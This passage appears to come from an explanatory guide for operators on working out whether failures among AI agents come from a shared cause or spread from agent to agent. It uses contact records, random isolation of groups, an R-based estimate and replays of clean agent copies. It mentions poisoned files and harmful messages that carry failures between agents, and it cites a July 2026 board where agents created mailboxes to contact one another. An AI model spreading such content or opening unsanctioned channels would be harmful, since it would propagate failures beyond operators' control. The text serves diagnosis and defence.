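| Third | 17 | 8 |

A shared cause that affects all agents at once produces many failures early and fewer later, while failures that spread from agent to agent start slowly and accelerate. But a faulty update that the operator installs on two agents, then four, then eight will look like an epidemic, and a poisoned file that hundreds of agents read at once will look like a faulty update installed on all of them together, even if another agent wrote the file.

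If complete contact records show that an agent failed before it read anything from other failed agents, it did not catch the failure from them. On the July 2026 message board, for example, the second agent to create a mailbox had apparently not seen the first mailbox. Contact followed by failure is weaker evidence that the failure spread.

Comparing the failure rates of agents that had contact and similar agents that had none helps to estimate how many failures contact caused. If 30% of exposed agents fail, compared with 10% of unexposed agents with the same model, prompt and kind of task, contact probably explains about two thirds of the failures among exposed agents. The comparison is unreliable if agents seek contact because they are already in trouble, as some did in July 2026.

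Cutting links is a more direct test. The operator can choose half the groups at random, close every known route into and out of them, and leave their models, prompts and tasks unchanged. If the closed groups then have as many new failures as the open ones, the likely explanation is a shared cause or a leak the operator missed. Failures that began before the cut should not count, because agents may already have read the harmful content.

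If both processes are at work, the operator can tell how much each contributes from the size of the drop. When R is below 1, each seed leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) failures, so if cutting all links reduces failures from 40 to 10 per week, R was about 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. Further separation cannot remove the remaining 10, so the operator has to look for their causes in what the agents share.

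Operators can also run a test on agents that epidemiologists cannot run on people. They can start many clean copies of a failed agent and give each one the original task without any material from other agents. If the copies fail as often as the original agents did, transmission is not needed to explain the failures. If they fail only after reading a particular message or file, that message or file carries the failure. Changing the model, prompt or data source one at a time and repeating the test can then show which shared component is at fault.
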